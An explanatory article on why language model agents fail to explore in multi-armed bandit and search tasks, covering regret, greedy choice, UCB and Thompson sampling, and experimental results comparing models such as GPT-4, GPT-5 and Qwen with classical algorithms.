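# Exploration failures in language model agents and the role of imitating human text

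## Exploration, regret and language models as decision-makers

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which choose an action (such as pressing a button, sending a query or changing a piece of code), see the result and choose again, often many times. On an unfamiliar task, the agent does not know beforehand which actions work, so it has to try some that may turn out badly. Researchers call it an exploration failure when the agent misses the best action because it learned too little about the alternatives. The usual form is early commitment, where the agent settles on one option before it has tested the others enough to rule them out.

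Many experiments have found exploration failures in language models, though results differ widely between models and tasks. One proposed explanation is that much of the models' training consists of imitating human writing, which tends to record what people chose more fully than how they searched. Judging that explanation requires a precise definition of good exploration, and the study of sequential decision-making, a much older field, provides one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces one of that field's standard methods to 1933 work on clinical trials with two treatments.

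### The bandit problem and regret

The field's simplest model is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines that look identical but pay out at different average rates, and can learn the rates only by playing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a version with K options and T rounds. Each option a has a fixed average reward μ(a), unknown to the agent. In each round t, the agent picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that option's distribution. It does not see what rewards the other options would have given.

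That last condition makes the problem hard. An investor who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did, and so doesn't need to buy a bad stock to learn about it. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns only whether the visitor clicked on that one. An agent in the news site's position needs exploration, which means choosing an action for the information it may give, even if that lowers the immediate reward. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on present information. The agent has a limited number of rounds to divide between the two.

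Regret measures how well an agent handles this conflict. It is the reward lost by not having chosen the best option every time:

$$R(T) = \mu^{*} T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, so μ*T is the total reward an agent could expect from choosing that option in all T rounds. The sum adds up the average rewards of the options the agent chose, where a_t is its choice in round t. Because the formula uses average rewards rather than actual payouts, an agent that chooses badly but gets lucky still has high regret.

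If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, the agent keeps losing a constant amount per round on average. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) takes this as the goal for any bandit algorithm. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of T.

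### Why greedy choice gets stuck

Greedy choice means always taking the option with the best average reward so far. A similar approach, fitting an estimate to the data and then acting on it, works well in ordinary statistics, but in a bandit problem the agent's choices determine which data it gets.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, while option B gives 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The agent tries each once and then chooses greedily, always picking the option with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A gives 0 and B gives 1 on the first tries. The agent then never tries A again, because A's average stays at 0 and B's one success keeps its average above 0. The agent loses an average of 0.2 per round compared with choosing A, so its regret after 1,000 rounds is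 about 200, out of the 600 that A would have yielded on average.

Averaged over all runs, this bad start alone adds 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 to regret per round indefinitely, so the expected regret of greedy choice grows in proportion to T. The chance of permanent failure is higher than 0.16, because the agent can also get stuck on B when both options return 0 at first, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the agent then breaks ties at random, B is the first to return a reward with probability 0.4, and the agent stays on B. This raises the chance of permanent failure to at least 0.16 + 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.256.

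Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure of greedy choice to missing feedback, since the agent sees only the reward of the option it chose. If it saw every option's reward in every round, greedy choice would work well, even though the agent would still make its decisions one after another.

More initial trials make greedy choice less likely to fail, but they do not rule failure out. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, citing *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), note that greedy choice can fail after any number n of initial trials per option, with a probability of order 1/√n. This is best read as a statement about closely matched options, since a large gap shows up quickly. Planning a few steps ahead does not rule out failure either. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, modelled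 a succession of agents, each of which inherits the full record of its predecessors and plans optimally for a short episode. Each agent has some reason to explore, because it can use what it learns early in its episode later in that episode. With two options and a small cost per trial, the succession still abandons the better option with positive probability, for any fixed episode length.

Greedy choice can still achieve low regret when many options are nearly optimal, or when the situation varies enough from round to round to produce informative data without deliberate exploration. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies which known relations between options let greedy choice succeed and which leave it permanently stuck on a suboptimal option. When the options have no known relation to each other, greedy choice normally risks getting stuck.

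### Three rules that keep exploring

The simplest fix is epsilon-greedy choice, which takes the option that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any option at random. With ε = 0.1, the agent stuck on B in the example picks A in one round out of twenty, since half of its random picks land there. If A gives a reward on its first new trial, its average rises from 0 to 0.5, and A is likely to become the preferred option soon. But the random picks never stop, so an agent that has correctly settled on A still plays B in one round out of twenty and loses 0.01 per round on average.

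A constant ε therefore also makes regret grow in proportion to T, as Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). They proved that regret grows only logarithmically if ε falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of choices so far, but the designer must know a minimum gap between the best and second-best options. In their simulations on seven test problems, this rule beat its rivals on most of them when well tuned, but its performance deteriorated fast when badly tuned.

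The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, aims its exploration at the options about which the agent has the least data. In the version that Auer and colleagues call UCB1, the agent tries every option once and from then on picks the option j with the highest index:

$$\text{index}_j = \bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

The first term is option j's average reward so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, where n is the total number of choices the agent has made so far and n_j is the number of times it has chosen j. The index is roughly the highest average reward that the option could plausibly have, given the data. Slivkins explains that an option's index can be high because its rewards have been high or because the agent has hardly tried it, and either is a good reason to choose it.

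In the bad start, A's average is 0 and B's is 1 after one trial each. Both options have a bonus of √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, so A's index is 1.18 and B's is 2.18, and the agent chooses B, as the greedy agent did. Each further choice of B shrinks B's bonus, because n_B rises faster than ln n. It also enlarges A's bonus, because n rises while n_A stays at 1. Even if B happens to pay every time, the agent returns to A on the seventh choice, because after six choices, five of them B, A's index is √(2 ln 6) ≈ 1.89 and B's is 1 + √(2 ln 6 / 5) ≈ 1.85. If B fails on the third or fourth choice, the agent returns to A on the fifth.

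This result does not depend on the particular numbers. B's average cannot exceed 1, and its bonus shrinks towards 0 as the agent keeps choosing B. A's bonus grows without limit for as long as the agent ignores A, so A's index must eventually exceed B's.

Auer and colleagues also bounded the regret from these returns. For two options that differ by Δ, the expected regret of UCB1 after n choices is at most (8 ln n)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ. With Δ = 0.2, the bound is about 277 after 1,000 choices, which guarantees nothing, since choosing B every time would give a regret of only 200. After 100,000 choices the bound is about 461, while an agent stuck on B would have a regret of 20,000.

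Thompson sampling, the method from 1933, replaces the bonus with a random draw from the agent's beliefs. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's unknown success rate. In each round it draws one rate from each distribution, chooses the option with the highest draw, and uses the reward to update that option's distribution. When rewards are 0 or 1, the beta distribution is a convenient choice. It has two parameters, α and β, which both start at 1, making every rate equally likely. A success adds 1 to α, a failure adds 1 to β, and the distribution's mean is α/(α + β).

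After the bad start, A has the parameters (1, 2) and B has (2, 1), so their means are 1/3 and 2/3. The draw for A still exceeds the draw for B with probability 1/6, in which case the agent goes back to A in the next round.

Russo and colleagues illustrate how Thompson sampling allocates trials with an agent that has tried one option 1,000 times with 600 successes, a second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and a third 5 times with 2 successes. Greedy choice would stay with the first option, probably for ever. Epsilon-greedy choice would split its random trials equally among the three, although the second has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best given the data, which is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 respectively. Language models are usually compared with UCB1 and Thompson sampling, with greedy choice as the example of what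 to avoid.

### A language model as the agent

Experimenters describe a bandit problem in words so that a language model can play it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues presented the problem either as a choice between buttons or as a choice of which advertisement to show a user. Each prompt described the task and gave the number of rounds and the history so far. The history either listed every choice and its reward or summarized how many times each option had been chosen and its average reward. The model answered with a choice, the test environment drew the reward, and the next prompt included the result, so a game of 100 rounds takes 100 separate queries.

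The model's weights, the numerical parameters set in training, do not change during the game. Everything the agent learns about the buttons is in the prompt, so deleting the history erases it. Researchers call this in-context learning. After the bad start in the example, the prompt would record that A gave a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, and the next choice would depend on how the fixed weights respond to that text. Nothing computes a UCB bonus or draws from a beta distribution unless the model does so itself or someone adds a program to do it.

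Chain-of-thought reasoning lets the model do some of these calculations. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate steps, which become part of the text from which it predicts its answer. It can tally the results, write that it has tried A only once, and choose accordingly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used an instruction in the prompt to get the model to reason this way.

They also varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's output. At temperature 0 the output is deterministic, so any exploration has to come from how the model responds to the history. At temperature 1 the output is sampled from the model's probabilities, which may or may not be spread over several options. Even when they are, the effect can be closer to epsilon-greedy choice than to Thompson sampling, because the probabilities may not match each option's chance of being best.

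Most of the models and prompts in that study failed to explore reliably. The study also counts an agent as failing to explore if it does the opposite of committing early, spreading its choices almost evenly to the end and never acting on what it has seen.

### How training works, and where imitation comes in

The weights behind these choices come from training, which for most current models has three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict human text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to each token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the following quantity, averaged over a huge collection of texts, as small as possible:

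$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(w_k \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})$$

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives this formula in slightly different notation. N is the number of tokens in the text, w_k is the token in position k, and p_θ is the probability that the model assigns to that token given the earlier ones. For example, the quantity falls when the model raises its probability for "jumps" after "The quick brown fox".

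In machine learning, imitation, or behaviour cloning, means training a model to reproduce a demonstrator's recorded choices. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that next-token prediction, the pretraining objective, is an instance of it. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. The objective contains no reward, so training does not favour text better than the demonstrators wrote. The model learns to make each choice as often as they did. If writers continue a certain kind of passage one way four times out of five, a perfectly trained model does so with probability 0.8.

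The model, though, imitates the act of writing. A travel blog that recommends a restaurant shows how people write recommendations, but it may leave out the bad dinners the writer had before finding that restaurant. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) makes a similar point about mathematical texts, which often state a problem and its answer but omit the derivation. The writer knew things that the text does not record, and the resulting loss to an imitator is called the imitation gap.

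In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples, often written by people, that show how to respond to requests. The objective is usually the same as in the first stage, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) even calls the two stages "no different". The model is therefore still learning to imitate text, but the text is more carefully chosen.

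In the third stage, training on reward, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a score, and the weights change so that outputs with higher scores become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes, the score is a prediction of which response people would prefer. For mathematics or programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the answer. Because the data now come from the model's own attempts, training can in principle reinforce behaviour that no demonstrator showed.

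Reinforcement learning does not have to come after pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons about what the next token of ordinary text will be and earns a reward for predicting it correctly. The target is still human text, but the model produces the reasoning itself.

### Exploring during a task and exploring during training

Training on reward involves a second kind of exploration. The model has to produce varied outputs during training, because the procedure can reinforce only what the model has tried. If every attempt at a hard problem fails in the same way, no attempt earns more reward than another, and the procedure has no basis for changing the weights. When an attempt succeeds, the resulting change to the weights lasts and affects all later tasks.

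A finished model that presses buttons in a bandit problem is exploring within a task, not during training. Its weights are fixed, it keeps what it discovers only while that information stays in the prompt, and its regret accumulates within a single task. Either kind of exploration can occur without the other. A model may try an enormous variety of outputs during training and still choose greedily afterward, if the training tasks never rewarded it for testing an unfamiliar option. Conversely, a model could learn to explore within a task from imitation alone, given demonstrations that show the search as well as its result.

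Classical theory is of limited help here because it mostly concerns agents that start from scratch. Foster and Rakhlin say it is unclear what role deliberate exploration will play in systems built on powerful pretrained models. They expect it to remain a fundamental capability, though perhaps in a form very different from the classical one.

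## Failures to find the best option in bandit problems

In March 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues published the first version of a study on whether language models explore without special training. Earlier experiments had shown that models can learn to explore when researchers train them to. In a 2023 test with two options, GPT-3.5 had done slightly worse than greedy choice, but the games were too short to separate greedy choice from UCB. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both in versions from June 2023, and a compressed version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

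### The five-button test

The main task, called the hard instance, has five options. The best one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, so the gap is 0.2. Most games lasted 100 rounds. Even if an agent used all 100 rounds to try each option 20 times, a given worse option would still look at least as good as the best one about one time in eight. An easier version has four options and a gap of 0.5, with success rates of 0.75 for the best option and 0.25 for the others.

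The prompts differed in five features with two settings each, giving 32 designs. The first three were the scenario (buttons or advertisements), the form of the history (a full list or a summary) and whether the model reasoned before answering. The fourth was whether the prompt included a hint about exploration. In the button scenario, the hint briefly told the model that it was a bandit algorithm, while in the advertisement scenario it explained the need to balance exploration and exploitation. The fifth was whether the model named one option or gave a probability for each, from which the test program then drew an option.

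Each feature had a rationale. For example, a summary could help a model that makes arithmetic errors, and asking for probabilities could help a model that can identify a good mix of options but cannot choose randomly from it. The basic prompt used the button scenario without a hint, listed every past choice and reward instead of summarizing them, and asked for one button without any reasoning or probabilities.

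GPT-3.5 was cheap enough to test with 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, 20 runs each, which took about 200,000 queries. GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much, so it was tested on the hard task with only ten representative combinations, ten runs each.

### Measuring failure without relying on reward

In experiments of this size, reward could not separate good agents from bad ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescaled it so that always pressing a bad button would score 0 on average and always pressing the best button would score 1. Luck in the payouts alone gives the score of a 100-round run a standard deviation of about 0.24. Thompson sampling had a median score of 0.47 and greedy choice 0.40, a difference too small to detect in ten runs. GPT-4 with the basic prompt scored 0.63, higher than both, although it stopped pressing the best button altogether in half of its runs.

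Longer games would reveal the difference, but 20 runs of 500 rounds take 10,000 queries for a single prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore measured two kinds of behaviour that lead to poor reward in the long run.

A suffix failure is a run in which the agent never chooses the best option again after some round. The name refers to the final stretch, or suffix, of the sequence of choices. The greedy agent in the earlier example has a suffix failure because it stays on option B forever after a bad start. In the main results, a run counts as a suffix failure if the agent never chose the best option in the second half of the game. Such an agent is unlikely to recover in a longer game.

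The opposite error is to keep spreading choices evenly until the end, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a uniform-like failure. To detect it, they multiplied the least-chosen option's share of rounds by the number of options. This evenness score is 1 for a perfectly even split and 0 if the agent never tries one of the options. A good agent's score falls during the game as the agent stops choosing the poor options.

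The table shows their results for the hard task with buttons after 100 rounds. Each of the three algorithms had 1,000 runs. The temperature was 0 unless the table lists it as 1.

| Agent | Median reward (rescaled) | Suffix failures | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
| Greedy choice | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
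| Basic prompt, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 |
| Basic prompt, answer as probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| Basic prompt + reasoning | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 |
| Basic prompt + summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 |
| Basic prompt + hint | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 |
| Hint + summary + reasoning | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Hint + summary + reasoning, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.19 |
| Hint + summary + reasoning, answer as probabilities | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 |
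| Hint + summary + reasoning, with a repeated reminder to reason | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

Seven of the ten GPT-4 settings had suffix failures in at least 20% of runs. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 happened to find the best button early in some runs and pressed it almost every time from then on. In the other runs, it pressed that button only a few times. Its median reward looked good because of the first group. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues increased the number of rounds to 500 with the same prompt, more than 60% of the 20 runs ended in suffix failure, and the average reward fell far below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

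The two settings that required probabilities as answers had uniform-like failures instead of suffix failures. In a follow-up over 200 rounds, GPT-4 spread its choices as evenly at the end as it had earlier, and it earned clearly less reward than the standard algorithms.

The other two models did worse. GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85% of runs at temperature 0, even with the hint, the summary and reasoning. Llama 2's rate ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the prompt.

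On the easier task, GPT-4 earned high rewards without any suffix failures in most settings. It chose the option with the best average so far in nearly every round, much like a greedy algorithm, although the greedy algorithm had suffix failures in 19% of runs on this task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that very little exploration is enough when the gap is large. They also discuss an experiment from the same period in which GPT-4 converged quickly on the better of two options. The gap in that experiment was 0.6, so the result is compatible with failure on the hard task.

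### The one prompt that worked

Only the last setting in the table avoided both failures. It combined the hint, an outside summary of the history, and chain-of-thought reasoning at temperature 0. GPT-4 did not reliably reason when the request appeared only in the opening instructions, so the researchers repeated "Let's think step by step" at the end of each query. Without this repetition, the same prompt led to suffix failures in three out of ten runs. The aids also worked only in combination. GPT-4 still had suffix failures in 60% of runs when only the summary was added to the basic prompt, and in 70% when only the hint was added.

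Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested the successful prompt in 40 runs of 200 rounds each. GPT-4 had suffix failures in 3% of runs, close to UCB's 2%. It switched buttons often and settled on the best one slowly, much like Thompson sampling. Its median reward was 0.54, still below the 0.60 for greedy choice, so calling the prompt a success depends on the failure measures and what they imply for longer games.

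When the full list of past choices replaced the summary, suffix failures rose to 12%. The paper takes this as a sign that the summary was essential, which would be a problem for more complex tasks. In a bandit problem, a count and an average for each option contain everything the agent needs to know. But if there are very many options, or the best option depends on the situation, someone has to design a useful summary first.

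The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. The percentages correspond to about five failures in 40 runs against one in 40, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the two prompts were equally good. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a separate experiment that provides better support. Park and colleagues ran the same hard task for 100 rounds with GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o, and both models succeeded. They prompted the models to reason and give a probability for each option, and they presented the history using importance weighting, which adjusts each observed result for how likely the agent was to choose that option. Without the weighting, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures.

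### Too greedy or too uniform?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried to find out what goes wrong in individual choices. They generated 30-round histories of the hard task, showed each one to GPT-3.5 and asked only for the next choice. They used 50 histories for every combination of prompt and type of history. They counted how often the model chose the option with the best average so far, because doing so frequently would suggest greed. They also counted how often it chose the least-tried option, to see whether it tended to spread its choices evenly.

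The answer depended heavily on how the history was produced. UCB itself chose the least-tried option in 46% of cases when the history came from random choices, but in only 9% when it came from UCB. This is probably because random choices leave some promising options with too few trials, so UCB goes back to them. In a history produced by UCB, the least-tried option usually has few trials because it did badly.

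With two of the four GPT-3.5 prompts, the model's choices still differed from those of UCB and Thompson sampling. Given a summary but no hint or reasoning, it chose the best-looking option in 82% to 94% of cases, which suggests it was too greedy. Given a hint and the full list, it did so in only about 20% of cases and often chose the least-tried option, which suggests it was too uniform. With the other two, the basic prompt alone and the basic prompt plus reasoning, its choices mostly resembled those of the two algorithms, but the model still failed in full games.

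A single choice is weak evidence of how well an agent explores, because exploration depends on the sequence of choices. An agent that picks the best-looking option 60% of the time may use the remaining rounds to test uncertain options, or it may waste them on options it has already tested thoroughly. Small biases can also build up over a full game. The experiment did not establish whether the models were generally too greedy or too uniform, and it did not include GPT-4.

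### Choosing between two peers

Choi, Li and colleagues used a bandit problem to test delegation in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026). A language model had to pass each simple arithmetic question, such as 10 + 32, to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5. Before each choice, the model saw how many questions each peer had received and how many it had answered correctly.

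Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 30 runs of 50 rounds each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 ran with their default settings, and Qwen at a temperature of 1.2. The prompt contained close equivalents of all three aids that had worked for GPT-4 in 2024: a summary of the history, a request to reason carefully, and a note that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored.

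In most runs, each of the three models chose the better peer either close to 0 or close to 50 times. The models settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, whether or not it was the better one. UCB's runs formed a single cluster towards the high end, and UCB continued to test the weaker peer some of the time.

The number of runs that ended on the wrong peer is a poor measure of failure here because the peers differ so little in accuracy. Even an agent that asked each peer 25 questions would see the worse peer ahead about one time in five. The choice also matters little, since always choosing the worse peer gives only five fewer correct answers in 50 on average. The exploration failure shows more clearly in how the models committed to one peer after so little evidence and did not check again.

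Choi and colleagues also varied peer A's success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 while keeping peer B's at 0.5. The choices stayed polarized throughout, including when the peers were equally good and committing early did no harm. Qwen often gave nearly all questions to peer A even when A answered only 10% of them correctly. With a gap that large, a few questions to each peer would usually have shown that B was better. GPT-5 explored somewhat more broadly than the other two models, but still less steadily than UCB.

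A further experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that Qwen failed partly because it lacked a good strategy and partly because it could not carry one out. Qwen chose between peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and the researchers counted the runs in which it preferred the worse peer over the last ten rounds. This happened in 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt and in 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula. It never happened when a program calculated the UCB scores and Qwen only had to choose between the peers.

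The same tendency appeared in a more realistic test, in which GPT-5 and three smaller models consulted one another on graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 had access to each model's record and was instructed to balance exploration and exploitation. It consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been a sensible choice, but GPT-5 consulted the other models too rarely to have much basis for knowing.

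Early commitment was more clearly harmful when ten copies of Qwen each held different passages of text and had to find the peer with the relevant one. The right peer to ask changed from question to question, but the copies still tended to keep asking the same one, and they did worse than if they had chosen at random.

### Repetitions with newer models

Suffix failures also occur in models released after 2023. Later papers, including *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), have used the same measure. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, April 2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on a bandit task modelled on the 2024 one. Across 20 runs of 500 rounds each, the model had suffix failures in 90% of runs at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and in 85% at a temperature of 1.

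Llama's regret at temperature 0 was 90 out of a possible 100, compared with 17.6 for UCB, 25.7 for Thompson sampling and 48.5 for greedy choice. Llama chose the best option in 10% of all rounds, which is consistent with 18 runs that almost never chose it and two that almost always did. It did worse than greedy choice because greedy choice tries every option once before committing to one.

In other tests, models also often left options untried. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Qwen3-32B had tried an average of 1.1 out of five options after nine turns of an abstract bandit problem, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite about three, whether the options' names were helpful or misleading. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 models without chain-of-thought reasoning tried about a quarter of the ten options.

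Larger models do not always explore better. *TextBandit* (2025) compared models without visible reasoning and found that Qwen3-4B chose the best option in 89.2% of rounds, while the larger Qwen3-8B did so in 37.5% and Llama-3.1-8B in 31.6%. The models often stuck with an option they had happened to choose at the start.

Later work also supports the 2024 finding that small changes to a prompt can matter a great deal. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on tasks with three and five options, and found that explicit instructions to explore reduced regret considerably. But the prompt that worked for GPT-4 in 2024 does not work in general, since Choi and colleagues used the same kinds of aid and still saw all three models they tested commit early.

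The evidence on temperature is mixed. Raising it from 0 to 1 made little difference to GPT-4 with the basic prompt in 2024 or to Llama-3.1 8B in 2026. But at a temperature of 1.5, Llama had no suffix failures and chose the best option in 67.5% of rounds. Its regret fell to 34.6, which was lower than greedy choice's but about twice UCB's. Gurjar and colleagues point out that temperature adds randomness to individual tokens, so a higher setting may only change the wording of an answer or make it invalid. When the answer is just the name of a button, a different token more often means a different action.

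*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) argues that sampling settings mainly change how behaviour looks, while the underlying strategy stays rigid. In one of its two tasks, both options give a reward with probability 0.25. An agent that settles on either option loses nothing, so this task can reveal rigidity but can't show whether it reduces reward. The other task, with success rates of 0.75 and 0.25, is a fairer test of that.

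Of the 2024 findings, the need for an outside summary has held up least well in newer models. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploitation alone by giving models a complete list of results for five options and asking which had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the list was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini, added in a later version of the study, answered correctly every time.

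Harris and Slivkins consider this a partial explanation of the 2024 failures. A model may drop the best option because it miscalculated that option's average from the history, which is an error of exploitation. This does not explain GPT-4's failures when the prompt supplied the averages, or GPT-5's failures in the delegation test, where the prompt also gave each peer's success rate. A model can have the correct averages and still fail to check whether an option with a lower average might be better.

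Reasoning before each choice helps, although how much depends on the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, found that it substantially lowered regret, including for models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1. None of the later experiments described here measured suffix failures in a recent reasoning model on the five-button task over hundreds of rounds. The closest is the delegation test with GPT-5, which had only two options and 50 rounds.

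In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. One of four buttons shows red with probability 0.9, while the others show red or green with equal probability. The model tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in each round, and then tries to identify the biased one. Only the final answer counts, so a test uses up a round but has no other penalty.

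Each model's shortfall can be split into two parts. The sampling loss is how far a perfect reasoner would fall short of the best possible result if it had only the evidence the model collected. The inference loss is the further shortfall from the model misreading that evidence. Across eight models, including GPT-5, extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Every model still had a higher sampling loss than the human participants.

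OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the sampling rounds and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final decision, yet its reasoning helped the final decision more. Too little reasoning therefore does not explain the small gain in sampling.

The best strategy in this task is to keep testing whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one, so the errors differ from early commitment. GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose buttons almost without regard to the evidence, much as in a uniform-like failure. Even in games of 15 rounds, the button it tested had only about a 25% chance of being the biased one, given the results so far. With extended reasoning, that figure rose to 61%.

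## Early commitment in search tasks and text environments

An agent with five buttons can try them all within a few rounds. Most practical tasks offer far too many options for that, so the agent has to decide where to look. In these tasks, early commitment means staying in one region while better solutions lie elsewhere. In *Failing to Explore* (January 2026), JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues built three such search tasks, small enough to work out how a good agent would proceed.

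Each task gives the agent a fixed budget of queries, 48 in the main comparison. The score is the best value the agent finds, divided by the highest possible value. A poor query uses up part of the budget but doesn't lower the score, so the agent has less reason to avoid uncertain options than in a bandit problem, where every poor choice lowers the total reward. The answers are exact, so repeating a query gains nothing, unlike in *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which simulated noisy laboratory measurements.

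### Three tasks with traps

The first task, HillSearch, hides a function on the interval from 0 to 10. The agent picks a number x and learns the value f(x). The function is a sum of bell-shaped hills:

$$f(x) = \sum_i h_i \exp\left(-\frac{(x - c_i)^2}{w_i}\right)$$

Hill i has centre c_i and height h_i, and w_i controls its width. In the main version, seven decoy hills have heights from 1 to 5 and w_i values of 0.1 or 0.2. The eighth, called the needle, has a height of 20 and a w_i of only 0.01. An agent that climbs the tallest decoy and stays there scores about 0.24. The prompt warns that the function may have many local peaks that are not the highest point.

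TreeSearch hides a value at each of 772 nodes in a branching network. The agent sees the layout, starts at the root and may query only nodes next to ones it has already reached. Six gateways lead away from the root, and each opens onto five long chains. Three gateways are traps. Their first node is worth 2, and the value rises by 1 at each of the next six steps, then by 1 only every fourth step, reaching about 16 after some 40 nodes. The good gateways start at 1 but gain 4 with each step, reaching the maximum value of 45 at the twelfth node.

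An agent that compares branches can detect the traps fairly easily, because by the second node a good branch has a value of 5 and a trap only 3. The agent could query two nodes behind each of the six gateways, which takes 12 queries, and then follow a good branch to its end with 10 more, leaving over half the budget unused.

In MaxSatSearch, the agent chooses true or false for each of 15 variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions its choices satisfy. Eighty of these are copies of one "gold" condition, which holds only if four particular variables all have the right values. The other 40 conditions don't involve those four variables, so satisfying them gives no information about the gold condition and can't raise the score above 0.33. A random choice of values satisfies the gold condition one time in sixteen.

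For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a short program for each task:

- For the hidden function, the program spends 80% of its queries on random points in equal sections of the interval and the rest near the best point found.
- In the tree, it picks among the reachable nodes at random, favouring those whose parent has a high value. The probability is proportional to exp(r/4), where r is the parent's value.
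- For the hidden conditions, it tries random values for half the budget and then changes one variable at a time in its best attempt. The 24 random attempts satisfy the gold condition at least once with probability 1 − (15/16)²⁴ ≈ 0.79.

### What the models scored

The table shows scores with 48 queries, averaged over 40 to 100 runs per model and task. "Minimal" and "medium" are levels of OpenAI's setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5 itself ran only at minimal effort.

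| Agent | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
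| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

No model matched the simple program on any task. GPT-5 trailed it by 0.06 on MaxSatSearch, but the gap may be due to chance because it is about as large as the uncertainty in GPT-5's average. In the tree, Qwen3-4B came within 0.05 of the program, but the other gaps are much larger. An agent that chose a gateway at random and followed it to the end would reach 45 half the time and about 16 otherwise, for an average score of 0.68. Eight of the ten model settings scored between 0.63 and 0.71, which suggests the models gained little from comparing branches.

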